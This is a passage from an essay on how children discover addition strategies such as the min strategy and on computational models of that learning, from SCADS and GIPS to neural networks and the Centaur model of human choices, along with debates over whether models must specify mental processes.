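2. how often she uses each one;
3. how quickly and accurately she carries out each one;
4. how she chooses among them for a particular problem.

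The invented child who took an average of 4.33 seconds over 5+3 shows why the distinction is useful. Suppose that a month later her average is 4 seconds. She may be using the min strategy faster, at two thirds of a second per count instead of one second. Or she may be counting at the same speed as before, but recalling the answer instead of counting everything on one trial in twelve. Both changes produce the same average, but a teacher who wanted to help her improve further might reasonably respond to them differently, because the first comes from practice at counting and the second from beginning to remember the sum.

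Changes in which strategy a child chooses for each sum are harder to see, because she can improve in this way without using any strategy more often or carrying it out any better. Suppose she uses the min strategy on half of her sums and count-all on the other half, regardless of the numbers involved. If she starts using the min strategy for sums like 9+1 and count-all for sums like 5+5, she will become faster overall, but a count of how often she uses each strategy will not show the change. Siegler and Araya report that, with experience, children do match strategies to problems better, and also become faster and more accurate at every strategy.

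### Watching children discover the min strategy

These studies compare children who already have the min strategy with children who don't, so they don't show how a child discovers it. Siegler and Eric Jenkins, a graduate student, tried to observe the discovery by watching the same children closely while they were learning. This was a microgenetic study, in which researchers make frequent observations throughout a period of rapid change and analyse them trial by trial.

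The researchers chose four- and five-year-olds who could add by counting everything or by recall but showed no sign of knowing the min strategy. The children had about three sessions a week for 11 weeks, with seven sums in each session. After every sum, the experimenter asked, "How did you solve that problem?" The researchers also filmed the children to compare each reply with what the child had visibly or audibly done.

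For the first seven weeks, neither number in a sum was larger than 5. In the eighth week, the children got challenge problems such as 2+23, which are easy for a child who counts up from 23 but practically impossible for a kindergartener who counts out both numbers from 1. In the last three weeks, they got a mix of small sums, challenge problems and sums in between, such as 9+3.

Most of the children found the min strategy. In an interim report in 1988, Siegler put the number at 7 out of 9. Some discovered it in the first five sessions and others only between the 25th and the 30th. The final account appeared in a book in 1989. Jones and VanLehn, who built a computer model of the discovery, count eight children in that version, and Siegler and Araya say that the large majority succeeded. More importantly, nobody had taught these children the strategy. They found it while practising sums. But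 the study followed only a few children, who did sums with a psychologist for 11 weeks, so it doesn't show how often others make the same discovery on their own.

The challenge problems raised the share of counting trials on which children used the min strategy from 15% to 65% within two sessions, and children kept using it when they went back to more ordinary sums such as 7+4. In the interim report, Siegler thought that the challenge problems had prompted some children to discover the strategy and led others to use it more. The later account includes only the second effect. Children who already had the min strategy used it much more, but those who did not tended to give up when they saw a sum like 2+23. The rise to 65% therefore shows how a known strategy spreads and is not evidence that hard problems cause discoveries.

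Children also did not need to fail before they found a better strategy. They often discovered the min strategy on easy sums, and after correct answers as well as mistakes, so the discovery could easily have gone undetected in a record of right and wrong answers. The children did not always notice it themselves. Some said that they had found a quicker way, but others told the experimenter that they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number.

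Most children used an intermediate strategy shortly before they discovered the min strategy. Children who use count-all on their fingers often count out each number first and then the total. In the intermediate strategy, which Siegler and Jenkins called the shortcut sum strategy, a child adding 3 and 5 counts from 1 to 8 just once, perhaps putting up a finger for each number after 5. She no longer counts everything twice but has not yet realised that she can begin at 5. A researcher who tested the children only at the beginning and end of the 11 weeks would have seen the min strategy replace count-all and had no reason to suspect a step in between.

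Once they had the min strategy, the children were slow to use it on other sums. This was true even of children who could explain that it saved counting, and of some who congratulated themselves on a "smart answer". None of them used it very often until the eighth week.

Each child solved between 140 and 210 sums and came up with at least two new strategies. Siegler and Jenkins were most surprised that no child ever counted the first number twice and ignored the second, or added one of the numbers again at the end, as a child experimenting blindly might have. They proposed that the children already had a rough idea that any method of adding must represent both numbers and combine them into one answer. They called this idea a goal sketch.

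Siegler and Kevin Crowley tested the proposal in 1994. They showed five-year-olds a puppet that added in three ways: by count-all, by the min strategy, and by a faulty method, counting the first number twice. The children judged how smart each way was. Those who did not yet use the min strategy had never used the faulty method either, but they rated the min strategy as much smarter than the faulty method and slightly smarter than count-all, the strategy they used most. So they could recognise a good way to add before they had thought of it themselves. Shrager and Siegler later built this ability into *SCADS*, a computer simulation of how children choose and discover strategies.

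## Programs that choose and discover addition strategies

In 1984, Siegler and Jeff Shrager published a program that does children's addition from start to finish, the kind of program Newell had called for. They had to specify how a child chooses a strategy for a particular sum, and why she later stops counting and recalls the answer instead. Siegler described a more general version in 1988.

### How the program picks a strategy

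The 1984 program first tries to recall an answer, and counts on simulated fingers if that fails. The 1988 version adds the min strategy and lets retrieval compete with the two counting strategies from the start. For each sum, it keeps a strength A for every possible answer. It also keeps a strength S for every strategy, based on how fast and accurate the strategy has been on that sum and on sums in general.

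Given a sum, the program goes through these steps:

1. It picks a strategy at random, in proportion to strength: P(strategy) = S(strategy) / total S of all strategies.
2. If it has picked a counting strategy, it counts and states the result.
3. If it has picked retrieval, it draws an answer from memory: P(answer) = A(answer) / total A of all answers to that sum.
4. It states this answer only if A(answer) > c, where c is the confidence criterion. Otherwise it goes back to step 1.
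5. It strengthens the link between the sum and the answer it stated, and updates the record of the strategy it used.

A new strategy has no record, so the program would hardly ever choose it. Siegler therefore gave new strategies "novelty points", extra strength that wears off with use, reasoning that people like to use abilities they have just acquired.

In Siegler's example for 2+1, the link to "3" has a strength of 0.80 and the links to all answers total 1.00, so retrieval produces "3" 80% of the time. If the criterion is 0.5, only "3" can pass, because the other answers share the remaining 0.20. The program rejects one recalled answer in five and picks a strategy again, so it never states a wrong answer to 2+1 from memory.

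Siegler contrasts this peaked distribution with a flat one for 3+5. As an invented example, suppose the strengths are 0.30 for 8, 0.25 for 7, and 0.15 each for 5, 6 and 9. None passes the criterion of 0.5, so the program always ends up counting, though it may try retrieval several times first. A lower criterion of 0.2 would let it state 7 or 8 from memory, but only 55% of those answers would be right.

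The strengths also determine how often the program answers from memory. If it picks retrieval with probability r, and a recalled answer passes the criterion with probability q, the share of sums it solves by retrieval is

rq / (rq + 1 − r).

With r = 0.5, this gives 44% for 2+1 (q = 0.8) and zero for 3+5. The program has no step that judges how hard a sum is, yet it counts to solve the hard sum and often recalls the answer to the easy one. A child who does the same need not be judging difficulty either.

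### Why accurate counting leads to less counting

The strengthening in step 5 also applies to answers the program reaches by counting. Suppose the program starts with the flat distribution for 3+5, counts out the sum in 100 trials, and adds 0.02 to an answer's link each time it states that answer. In one run, it gets 8 on 96 trials, and 7 and 9 on two trials each. In another, it gets 8 on only 60 trials, and 7 and 9 on 20 trials each.

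| Answer to 3+5 | Strength at the start | After 100 counts, 96% correct | After 100 counts, 60% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 2.22 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 5 and 6 together | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Total | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

With the criterion still at 0.5, the program could state 8 from memory after about 11 counts in the accurate run and about 17 in the careless run. By the end of the accurate run, it would recall 8 on 74% of attempts, and no wrong answer would be strong enough to state. By the end of the careless run, it would recall 8 on half its attempts, but the links to 7 and 9 would also have passed the criterion, so 44% of the answers it stated from memory would be wrong.

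Accurate counting thus leads the program to replace counting with retrieval. Retrieval is also the fastest strategy, so each success adds to its record and makes the program choose it more often. Mistakes slow this change but don't necessarily prevent it. In a version for multiplication, the program got 8 of its first 10 answers to 8×9 wrong, but ended up correct 99% of the time, because repeated addition produced 72 more often than any single wrong answer.

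Siegler found that children who carry out backup strategies accurately also tend to recall more answers correctly, whether they are adding, subtracting or reading words. This fits the model, but it would also happen if some children were better at all of these tasks. The kinds of mistakes children make are stronger evidence. A child who works out 8×4 by repeated addition may add one 4 too few or too many and get 28 or 36, or slip while adding and get 33. Children make the same kinds of mistakes when they recall products, as do adults under time pressure, and general ability would not explain the similarity.

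Some of the program's resemblance to children comes from what Siegler put into it. He made counting on harder for the program than counting from one, as it is for children. The program learned from its own results to use the min strategy on 9+1 and count from one on 5+5, though this follows almost directly from how hard he had made each strategy.

### SCADS and its filter

Neither the 1988 program nor its 1995 successor could invent a strategy. The 1995 program also kept records for types of sum, so that experience with one sum could help with similar ones. Shrager and Siegler's SCADS (1998) added the ability to discover strategies. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes the three parts that make this possible.

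One part of the program is an "attentional spotlight", a limited resource that the program uses to carry out unfamiliar strategies. As a strategy becomes automatic, the program uses more of the resource to look for a better one.

The search applies two rules to a record of the steps the program took on the previous sum. If the record contains a redundant sequence of steps, the program deletes one of the copies. If a strategy succeeds more often when its steps come in a particular order, the program creates a version that always uses that order.

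These rules can lead from count-all to the min strategy, as 3+5 shows. One rule removes the repeated counting from count-all, which leaves a single count from 1 to 8, the shortcut sum strategy. If the program does better when it starts with the larger number, the other rule makes it always start there. Once the program also drops the count up to 5, it counts only 6, 7, 8, which is the min strategy.

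The same rules also produce bad strategies, such as counting the first number twice. SCADS therefore filters each strategy by checking it against the goal sketch that Siegler and Jenkins attributed to children. For 3+5, counting 3 twice leaves out the 5, so the program discards that strategy without trying it.

*SCADS* lists eight ways in which the program behaves like children. The right-hand column of the table shows which part of the program is most likely responsible for each, judging by Siegler's description.

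| What children and the program both do | Likely source in the program |
|---|---|
| Use several strategies over a long period | Choosing strategies by chance, in proportion to strength |
| Choose strategies that suit the sum | Records of speed and accuracy |
| Discover the same strategies | The two search rules and the filter |
| Discover them in the same order | The search rules, starting from count-all |
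| Discover them without trial and error | The filter |
| Discover them without having failed | Attention freed by practice |
| Use a new strategy on few sums at first | The short record of the new strategy |
| Use it more widely after challenging problems | The poor results of count-all on those problems |

Some of these matches are stronger evidence for the model than others. Siegler says that his earlier findings with Jenkins and Crowley, on how children avoid faulty strategies, motivated the filter, so the avoidance of trial and error was nearly built into SCADS. Whether SCADS chooses strategies that suit the sum is a better test, because the program has to learn to do this. But psychologists had observed the main patterns before 1998, so the program reproduced known results and did not predict new ones.

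*The application and development of an addition goal sketch* compares Siegler's model with the view that children's understanding of addition develops through changes in their concepts. It concludes that children need a qualitative leap in this understanding to judge or learn advanced procedures accurately. If so, a model that starts with a complete filter leaves part of what children have to learn unexplained.

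A later version, SCADS\*, changed Siegler's view of how many strategies children have. It solves problems such as 18+16−16, on which Siegler and Stern had identified five strategies in German second graders. SCADS\* produces all five patterns of behaviour with only two strategies, doing the arithmetic and noticing that the 16s cancel. The other three patterns appear when the shortcut interrupts the arithmetic at different points. A child who notices the shortcut after adding 18 and 16 seems to use a different method from one who notices it before finishing the addition. The number of strategies seen in children's behaviour can therefore be higher than the number of processes that produce it.

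### Discovery by small changes

An earlier program, Neches's HPM (1987), reached the min strategy by a route that children don't seem to follow. It started from count-all and searched a complete record of its work for wasted steps, which took it through two intermediate strategies. Siegler and Jenkins looked for these two strategies in their recordings. They never found one, and they found the other only six times, all in one child who had already discovered the min strategy. Jones and VanLehn (1991), in *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses*, accept that HPM's steps can produce the transition, but doubt that children take them or could remember so much detail.

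Jones and VanLehn's program, GIPS, makes small changes to the conditions under which it takes each step. They report in *Acquisition of Children's Addition Strategies* (1994) that it goes through the two intermediate strategies that children use. Like the children in Siegler and Jenkins's study, and unlike many learning programs of the time, GIPS can learn without first getting stuck.

GIPS begins with the count-all strategy and a rule to stop raising fingers on a hand when the spoken count equals the number assigned to that hand. At that point the number of raised fingers always equals the assigned number too, so after many sums GIPS adds this match as a second condition for stopping. It then begins stopping as soon as the raised fingers match the assigned number, before the spoken count reaches it.

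GIPS decides whether to attempt a step by multiplying prior odds by one number for each condition that holds and another for each that doesn't. It attempts the step if the result is greater than 1. Suppose the prior odds are 0.5, matching fingers multiply them by 3, and an unmatched count multiplies them by 0.8. The result is 1.2, so GIPS stops raising fingers. The sum is still correct, and GIPS deletes the condition about the count. It then no longer needs to reset the count between hands, so it counts straight through from 1 to 8, which is the shortcut sum strategy. Later it deletes the condition about fingers in a similar way, so it can treat the first hand as finished without raising any fingers and continue counting from that hand's number.

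To get the min strategy, GIPS must also put the larger number on the first hand. Jones and VanLehn thought that a child might get confused on the second hand, where the spoken count no longer matches the number of fingers. They therefore made GIPS fail some of the time when the larger number was on the second hand, and it learned to avoid that arrangement. This part of the match with children's behaviour depends on failures that the modellers imposed. The user also has to tell GIPS whether each attempted step has worked, because the program cannot carry out the step and observe the result itself.

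### A later model drops the filter

Crowley, Shrager and Siegler (1997), in *Strategy Discovery as a Competitive Negotiation between Metacognitive and Associative Mechanisms*, argued that a model needs both simple learned associations and metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, to explain how children vary their strategies while avoiding faulty ones.

Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland (2014), in *Two Plus Three Is Five*, tried to do without metacognition. They objected that nobody had explained how children get the filter in SCADS, and that SCADS changes strategies much faster than children do. Their model uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to rewards become more likely. The experimenter in Siegler and Jenkins's study gave children similar feedback, telling them whether each answer was right and giving them a gold star if it was.

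The model can take five actions. It can count out the first number, count out the second, count all the raised fingers, raise one more finger while saying the next number word, or give the last number it said as its answer. It starts with count-all and a weak tendency to keep counting, because children already have a lot of practice saying the number words in order.

That tendency leads to the shortcut sum strategy. On 2+3, the model may continue counting after "two" instead of starting again from one, and stop when it recognises five as the answer. It also learns to recall the result of counting out one number, so it can produce "three" without counting up to it. Since an earlier reward is worth more, the model increasingly starts with the larger number, which gives the min strategy.

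The model answered wrongly on 13.4% of trials, compared with 15% for the children. Hansen and colleagues say it did not count one number twice, but they describe only the most common kinds of error, just over half of the total, because sorting them all would have taken too long. Most of these were retrieval errors, which the model makes because it uses the memory rules from Siegler's programs. The model was also limited to sums of no more than five and learned the order of its steps separately for each sum, so it can't explain why children extended the min strategy so quickly after problems like 2+23.

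These limits weaken the comparison with SCADS, but the model still undermines the claim that discovery needs a filter. Children may avoid bad strategies because their existing habits lead them towards good ones.

### Learning to count, and counting faster

In *A Small Math Model*, Rahman and Shrager (2025) have begun to rebuild Siegler's models as a neural network that learns to count as well as to add. The network uses the numbers 1 to 5 and two addition strategies, retrieval and finger-counting. It represents each number by a list of adjustable values and learns how much weight to give each number in a problem. When its confidence in a sum is low, it uses the counting it has learned so far, then trains on the result.

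Confidence here depends on how the network spreads probability p over all the answers, which Rahman and Shrager measure by entropy:

H = −Σ p log p.

If one answer has a probability of 0.80 and four others have 0.05 each, the entropy is about 1.1 bits. Five equally likely answers give 2.3 bits. Siegler's criterion depends only on the strength of the answer the program has just recalled, whereas entropy depends on the whole distribution.

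The network relied more on finger-counting as its counting improved, and less as it learned the sums. When addition began too early in training, poor counting slowed the network's progress for a while. Early on, it tended to answer 3+4 with 3 or 4, which are in the problem, or with 5, which comes next in counting. Siegler and Shrager had built a bias towards this last error into their 1984 program to represent children's experience of counting. The network acquired the bias from practice, so its training explains a bias that Siegler and Shrager had assumed.

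The network's use of finger-counting eventually fell to zero, whereas college students still work out some single-digit sums. The network does not yet discover strategies or choose among several ways of counting. Rahman and Shrager plan to add these abilities but have not yet reproduced the most distinctive results of SCADS.

*A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving*, published in *Cognitive Science* in April 2026, describes a program that chooses between counting and retrieval based on its estimate of how long each will take. Practice strengthens the program's memory for answers but also speeds up its counting, so it can keep using counting. Suppose retrieval takes 1.5 seconds, and counting takes 0.5 seconds plus 0.4 seconds per step. Counting is then faster for adding 2, at 1.3 seconds, but slower for adding 5, at 2.5 seconds. If practice halves the time per step, adding 5 by counting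 takes 1.5 seconds, the same as retrieval.

The data came from adults who spent three weeks learning alphabet arithmetic, in which C+3 is F because F is three letters after C. Adults already know the answers to small sums, so using letters lets researchers watch them learn from the beginning. Both the adults and the model memorised the larger problems earlier than the smaller ones, because retrieval saves more time on larger problems. In a second experiment, some people practised starting from neighbouring letters, such as A, B and C, and others from separated ones, such as A, C and E. The second group relied more on retrieval, and the model reproduced this difference. Retrieval did not completely replace counting in either simulation.

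In Siegler's program, by contrast, small sums tend to be the first solved by retrieval, because counting is usually accurate on them. The adults' results don't show that this is wrong for children, who make more counting mistakes and are learning a different task. Andras and Macizo (2026), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, describe a heated debate about how people solve single-digit sums and why larger ones take longer, which a simulation of adults learning letters can't settle for children.

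### A strategy that nobody put in

The programs described so far contain strategies, or at least the actions that make up strategies. Mickey and McClelland (2014), in *A neural network model of learning mathematical equivalence*, trained a network without giving it either. The network received an equation with one number missing and had to supply that number.

Children often misread problems such as 5 = 3 + \_\_. Some add all the numbers and answer 8, as if the equals sign were an instruction to add. In an earlier study by McNeil, 9-year-olds did worse than 7-year-olds on problems of this general kind.

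Mickey and McClelland suspected that textbooks were partly responsible, since textbooks usually put the addition on the left and the answer on the right. The researchers based the mix of equations in the network's training on the frequencies in an American second-grade textbook. Equations like 3 + 2 = \_\_ made up 55% of the training, and equations like 5 = 3 + \_\_ less than 2%.

At first the network's answers to the rare equations were poor and fairly random. Then it increasingly gave the sum of the two visible numbers and did worse than chance, and only later learned to answer correctly. It also became more likely to reconstruct the equation with the equals sign in its usual place on the right, an error children make when they try to remember such equations. When Mickey and McClelland gave the network equal practice on all types of equation, it learned them at the same pace, which suggests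 that the unequal practice caused the decline.

The network accounted for 81% of the variance in the children's results over time, but Mickey and McClelland had chosen two numbers to match its training time to the children's ages. They therefore fitted the timing of the decline, though the decline itself came from the training. They identified the add-all strategy only from the network's answers, counting any wrong answer within 1 of the total as add-all. The network behaves as if it followed a rule, but its designers never gave it one. A child who makes the same mistake may have an explicit belief about the equals sign or may, like the network, have learned from too many similar examples.

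This approach has not replaced models of step-by-step counting. The network handles only three single-digit numbers and processes them together. Mickey and McClelland think longer expressions would probably need a sequence of operations.

### What a matching program proves

If a program reproduces a pattern, its steps are sufficient to produce that pattern, given what the programmer supplied. To show that children use those steps, researchers would also need evidence against other programs that produce the same pattern. SCADS can reach the shortcut sum strategy by deleting repeated work, GIPS by changing its conditions for stopping, and Hansen and colleagues' model by continuing a habit of counting. All three then reach the min strategy, so researchers can't use that result to determine which process children use.

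The rule for choosing strategies raises the same problem. Siegler's 1988 program chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to its strength. In *A Unified Model of Arithmetic with Whole Numbers, Fractions, and Decimals*, Braithwaite and Siegler make the probability of choosing each rule in their program proportional to e<sup>gA</sup>, where A is the rule's strength and g is an adjustable number. For strengths of 0.8 and 0.2, the older formula gives the stronger option an 80% chance, and so does the newer one if g is about 2.3. If both strengths double, the older formula still gives 80%, but the newer one gives 94%. Psychologists can't measure these strengths directly in a child, however, so they would have to infer them from the same choices they want to explain.

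A program that produces a behaviour without some process can still disprove the claim that the process is necessary. If Hansen and colleagues' model matches children well enough, discovering good strategies does not require a filter. Mickey and McClelland's network likewise shows that the add-all mistake does not require an explicit rule about the equals sign. Children may still have the filter or the rule, and there are more formal doubts about whether any evidence could single out one process.

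A match with children's behaviour also supports a model less if the modellers built it in. Braithwaite and Siegler created faulty procedures in their program by removing parts of correct ones, so we should expect it to make recognisable errors. But they did not specify how its basic and advanced skills would be related. After the program learned from problems in a textbook series, differences in its basic skills went along with differences in its advanced skills, much as they do in children. This match is better evidence because it resulted from the simulation, although researchers had already found the relationship in children.

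A model is easier to refute when it makes new predictions. HPM predicted intermediate strategies that the children in Siegler and Jenkins's study barely used, which counted against it. Hansen and colleagues predict that children, like their model, sometimes recall the larger number and then count out the rest as in count-all. They suggest that earlier researchers may have recorded this as count-all. They also predict that children just discovering the shortcut sum strategy will sometimes count past the answer. Siegler and Jenkins had seen children do this, but had not reported how often or when.

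The two accounts disagree about what happens during the shortcut sum strategy. In SCADS, a child adding 3 and 5 keeps track of how far she has got through the 5 while she counts to 8. In Hansen and colleagues' model, she just keeps counting until she recognises 8 as the answer. Children make more errors with this strategy when the second number is larger, but both accounts can explain this, because a longer count gives a child more chances to lose her place, stop too early or forget the problem.

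## The case that inputs and outputs are enough

When programs such as SCADS and GIPS reproduce the same behaviour by different steps, researchers can look for better evidence to choose between them or ask whether the choice matters. If both programs gave the same answers, solution times and errors for every child, a teacher could use either one equally well. Behaviourists, psychologists who study the problems that minds have to solve, and researchers who want psychology to focus more on prediction have all argued, for different reasons, that an explanation can leave out the steps.

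### Skinner and the conditions outside the child

Besides objecting that inner causes need causes of their own, Skinner argued that psychologists have no practical use for them. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), he described behaviour as the last link in a chain of three. An animal goes a day without water, this makes it thirsty, and it drinks. Nobody can change the thirst directly, so a psychologist who wants the animal to drink has to withhold water. To predict whether it will drink, the psychologist can find out how long it has gone without.

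Skinner argued that a psychologist can skip the middle link, the inner state, though he did not deny that it exists. Suppose an animal's history h determines its inner state, s = g(h), and that state determines its behaviour, b = f(s). Then b = f(g(h)), so a psychologist can study how behaviour depends on history without finding out what s is.

For a child learning to add, h includes every sum she has met and what happened after each answer. Skinner tried to improve that history with a machine he could build without a theory of counting. He built it after visiting his daughter's arithmetic class in 1953. It gave a pupil one problem at a time and showed her immediately whether her answer was right.

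Some of the best evidence about children's arithmetic relates inputs to outputs. Mickey and McClelland traced a common mistake about the equals sign to the mix of equations in textbooks. Siegler and Jenkins got children to use the min strategy far more often just by changing the sums. In both cases the condition that mattered was outside the child, and a teacher can change it.

The harder sums that encouraged some children led others to give up. Skinner could, in principle, correctly answer that the children had different histories, but nobody has a record of every sum a five-year-old has met. An experimenter can, however, watch her fingers for a few minutes. Skinner granted that independent information about the middle link, between history and behaviour, would let a psychologist predict behaviour without knowing the history, but he thought such information was seldom available. Siegler's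 recordings and questions provide a good deal of it for children's counting.

### Explaining behaviour by the problem

In *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), John Anderson, who had spent years building models of mental steps, proposed explaining behaviour without them. His method, rational analysis, starts with a person's goal and environment. The theorist makes as few assumptions as possible about the person's mental limits, works out the best way to behave, and checks whether people behave that way. If they don't, the theorist revises the description of the goal or the environment and tries again.

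Anderson's main success was with memory. He argued that a person should first search the memories she is most likely to need, and stop when pG < C, where p is the chance that she needs the next memory, G is what she gains by finding it and C is the cost of looking. He and Lael Schooler then measured how the need for information changes over time. The longer it had been since a word last appeared in *New York Times* headlines, the less likely it was to appear on a given day, and the curve was much like the one for human forgetting. On this account, people forget as they do because old information is less likely to be useful, whatever the brain does to produce the forgetting.

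The same reasoning applies to addition. Suppose 60% of the sums a child meets are 2+2, 30% are 3+4 and 10% are 3+6, and she searches her memories one at a time for the answer. If she keeps them in order of frequency, she needs 0.6×1 + 0.3×2 + 0.1×3 = 1.5 checks on average. In the reverse order, she needs 2.5. She should therefore answer the most frequent sums fastest. A stack of cards, Siegler's table of strengths and a neural network could all produce this pattern, and the explanation would be the same for each. The stopping rule also implies that she should stop trying to recall a sum she has rarely met and count instead.

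Children generally answer small sums faster, and surveys of American textbooks have found that small sums appear more often. But small sums also take fewer steps to count, so Groen's model makes nearly the same prediction. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to give one group of children 3+6 much more often than 2+1. Rational analysis predicts that they would eventually answer 3+6 faster, while a child who always counts would still be slower on it.

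*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach from memory to reasoning and language. Supporters of the old idea that minds work by applying rules to symbols, as in logic or algebra, cited as evidence that people can combine familiar elements in new ways, produce sentences that nobody has said before and learn from very few examples. Griffiths and colleagues reply that neural networks now do these things too. For instance, about 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Such abilities are therefore no longer good evidence that people apply symbolic rules.

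The rules can still be the right account of the problem. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that when people reason almost logically, logic may correctly describe what they are computing, while something more like a neural network approximates it. They note that networks acquire these abilities only when their training data comes from symbolic systems, such as language, computer code and mathematics. The rules of addition can thus explain why a network answers 9 to 3+6, even if nothing in it resembles a rule, because the network learned from examples that follow those rules.

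This is an argument for explaining what a system computes separately from how it computes it, but Griffiths and colleagues think both need explaining. They write that successful models "will not provide theoretical value unless they can be interpreted", and call for tests that compare errors and response times as well as accuracy. A network only approximates the rules, so the rules can't explain where it departs from them. Similarly, the fact that 3+6 is 9 explains why most children say 9, but not why some say 8.

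### Where limits and ties bring the process back

A child with unlimited mental capacity whose only goal was to be right would answer every sum up to 99+99 immediately. Real children don't, so a rational analysis has to specify what they find effortful. Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, describe the same difficulty in research on perception. Models of an ideal observer, who makes the best possible use of the available information, often fail to match people until the modeller adds noise, limited memory or approximate reasoning.

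These additions include information about the process. If a child's effort depends mainly on the number of counts, she should use the min strategy on every sum. But if counting on from 6 is harder for her than counting from one, the best strategy depends on the sum, as Siegler found. To specify her effort, a theorist has to know that she counts and which kinds of counting she finds hard. Later researchers made such limits an explicit part of the method and called it resource-rational analysis. Including these limits improves the predictions but moves the account closer to a description of her mental steps.

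Two strategies can also be equally good. Suppose that a child takes 0.4 seconds per count when she starts from one and 1.2 seconds when she starts from 6, and that she is equally accurate either way. Both count-all and the min strategy then take her 3.6 seconds on 3+6. Her goal and her environment give her no reason to prefer either, and neither her answer nor her time shows which she used. Her time would differ on 1+6, which takes 2.8 seconds by count-all and 1.2 by the min strategy. Ma and Peters point out more generally that a task can have many solutions, especially if it is simple, as adding small numbers is.

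Rational analysis is good at explaining why children end up recalling common sums and why they choose faster strategies as they improve. It is less informative about what a particular child does on a particular day, because the child may switch between two adequate methods.

### Prediction before explanation

Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall argued in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (2017) that psychologists had put so much effort into explaining behaviour that they had produced many intricate theories with little ability to predict what people would do next. Their main worry was overfitting, which happens when a model fits the accidents of one set of data as well as the pattern behind them. They recommended judging a model as machine learning researchers do, by how well it predicts data that were not used to build it. They did not think that mental processes were irrelevant.

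Groen's 55 sums can illustrate this. Suppose that a child's time on each sum varies by chance from day to day, with variance v, and that her average times lie on the min strategy's straight line. A table of yesterday's times fits yesterday perfectly, but its average squared error in forecasting today's times is 2v, because chance affected both days. A line fitted to yesterday's times has only two adjustable numbers, and its average squared error in forecasting today's times is (1 + 2/55)v, or about 1.04v, which is little more than half the table's.

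Testing on new data also answers Pylyshyn's worry about theorists who add an adjustable number for every observation, because their models would predict new data badly. So we can put some trust even in a model with billions of adjustable numbers if it keeps predicting new results.

### Centaur

The largest attempt at such a model is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 and describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out each participant's session from 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and what they chose. The collection, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, largely from studies of learning and decision-making. They then fine-tuned Llama, training it further to predict each choice from the text before it. They left Llama's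 70 billion weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional weights, 0.15% as many.

They scored each prediction by −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random between two options scores 0.69. The main test used the 10% of participants they had kept out of training. Other tests used experiments that differed from those in Psych-101. One changed the story around a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, another offered three options where similar tasks in the training data had two, and a third tested logical reasoning, which Psych-101 does not include.

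| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | No comparison |

Centaur's score of 0.44 on new participants means that it typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. The gap on any one choice is modest, but Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues had a specialised model to compare it with. Centaur's uncertainty was also a better predictor of how long people took to respond than the cognitive models' uncertainty was.

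Pylyshyn's objection to a model that merely outputs the right response time applies here. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur itself takes the same time over every response, whereas a child who is unsure about 3+6 takes longer because she has more to do.

### Tests outside the training experiments

Predicting someone's next choice from her previous ones can be easy. Suppose a person picks option A 55 times, notices that B has started to give better rewards, and picks B for the next 45 trials. The rule "she will do the same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of her last 99 choices. But a program that started with A and used this rule to make its own choices would never switch to B.

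Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, therefore let Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices back to it. In a task of this kind, where the better option changed after 50 trials, Centaur adapted only weakly on average, and in some runs it never switched. That test compared Centaur with simulated learners rather than people, so the result is less direct than it looks. They did compare Centaur with people on the card-sorting task, which is not in Psych-101. Participants had to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changed. A specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did, and Centaur made many more errors than people when it played alone.

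Binz and colleagues had run a similar test and reached a more favourable conclusion. In a gambling task that lets people explore before they settle on an option, Centaur earned about as many points as people did (54.1 against 52.8) and sought out information to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that Centaur failed to reproduce the task's best-known result, that people explore more when they have more choices left. Both findings could be true if Centaur explores about as much as people on average but doesn't make this adjustment, which the task was designed to measure.

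Simple changes to an experiment can also produce behaviour that no person could match. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* reports tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues, in which Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, where people commonly manage about seven. They also got it to give reaction times of one millisecond. A model with a limited short-term memory could not have recalled 256 digits. Centaur had to learn human limits from examples, and it may exceed those limits in situations the examples don't cover.

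### Does Centaur use the task at all?

Other critics suspected that Centaur was predicting people's choices from habits, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, without using information about the experiment. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed the task and left only the previous choices, and Centaur still beat cognitive models. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested the four tasks on which Centaur did best. It still beat the cognitive models on all four when they deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order always to answer J.

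Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. Their second test is weak evidence for this, because Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do. If the text shows a participant who keeps choosing something other than J, a good model should predict that she will continue. Centaur also did significantly worse under every altered condition than with the original text, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed.

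Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader version of the test on 27 experiments, using eight smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived each change:

R = (ln k − altered score) / (ln k − original score)

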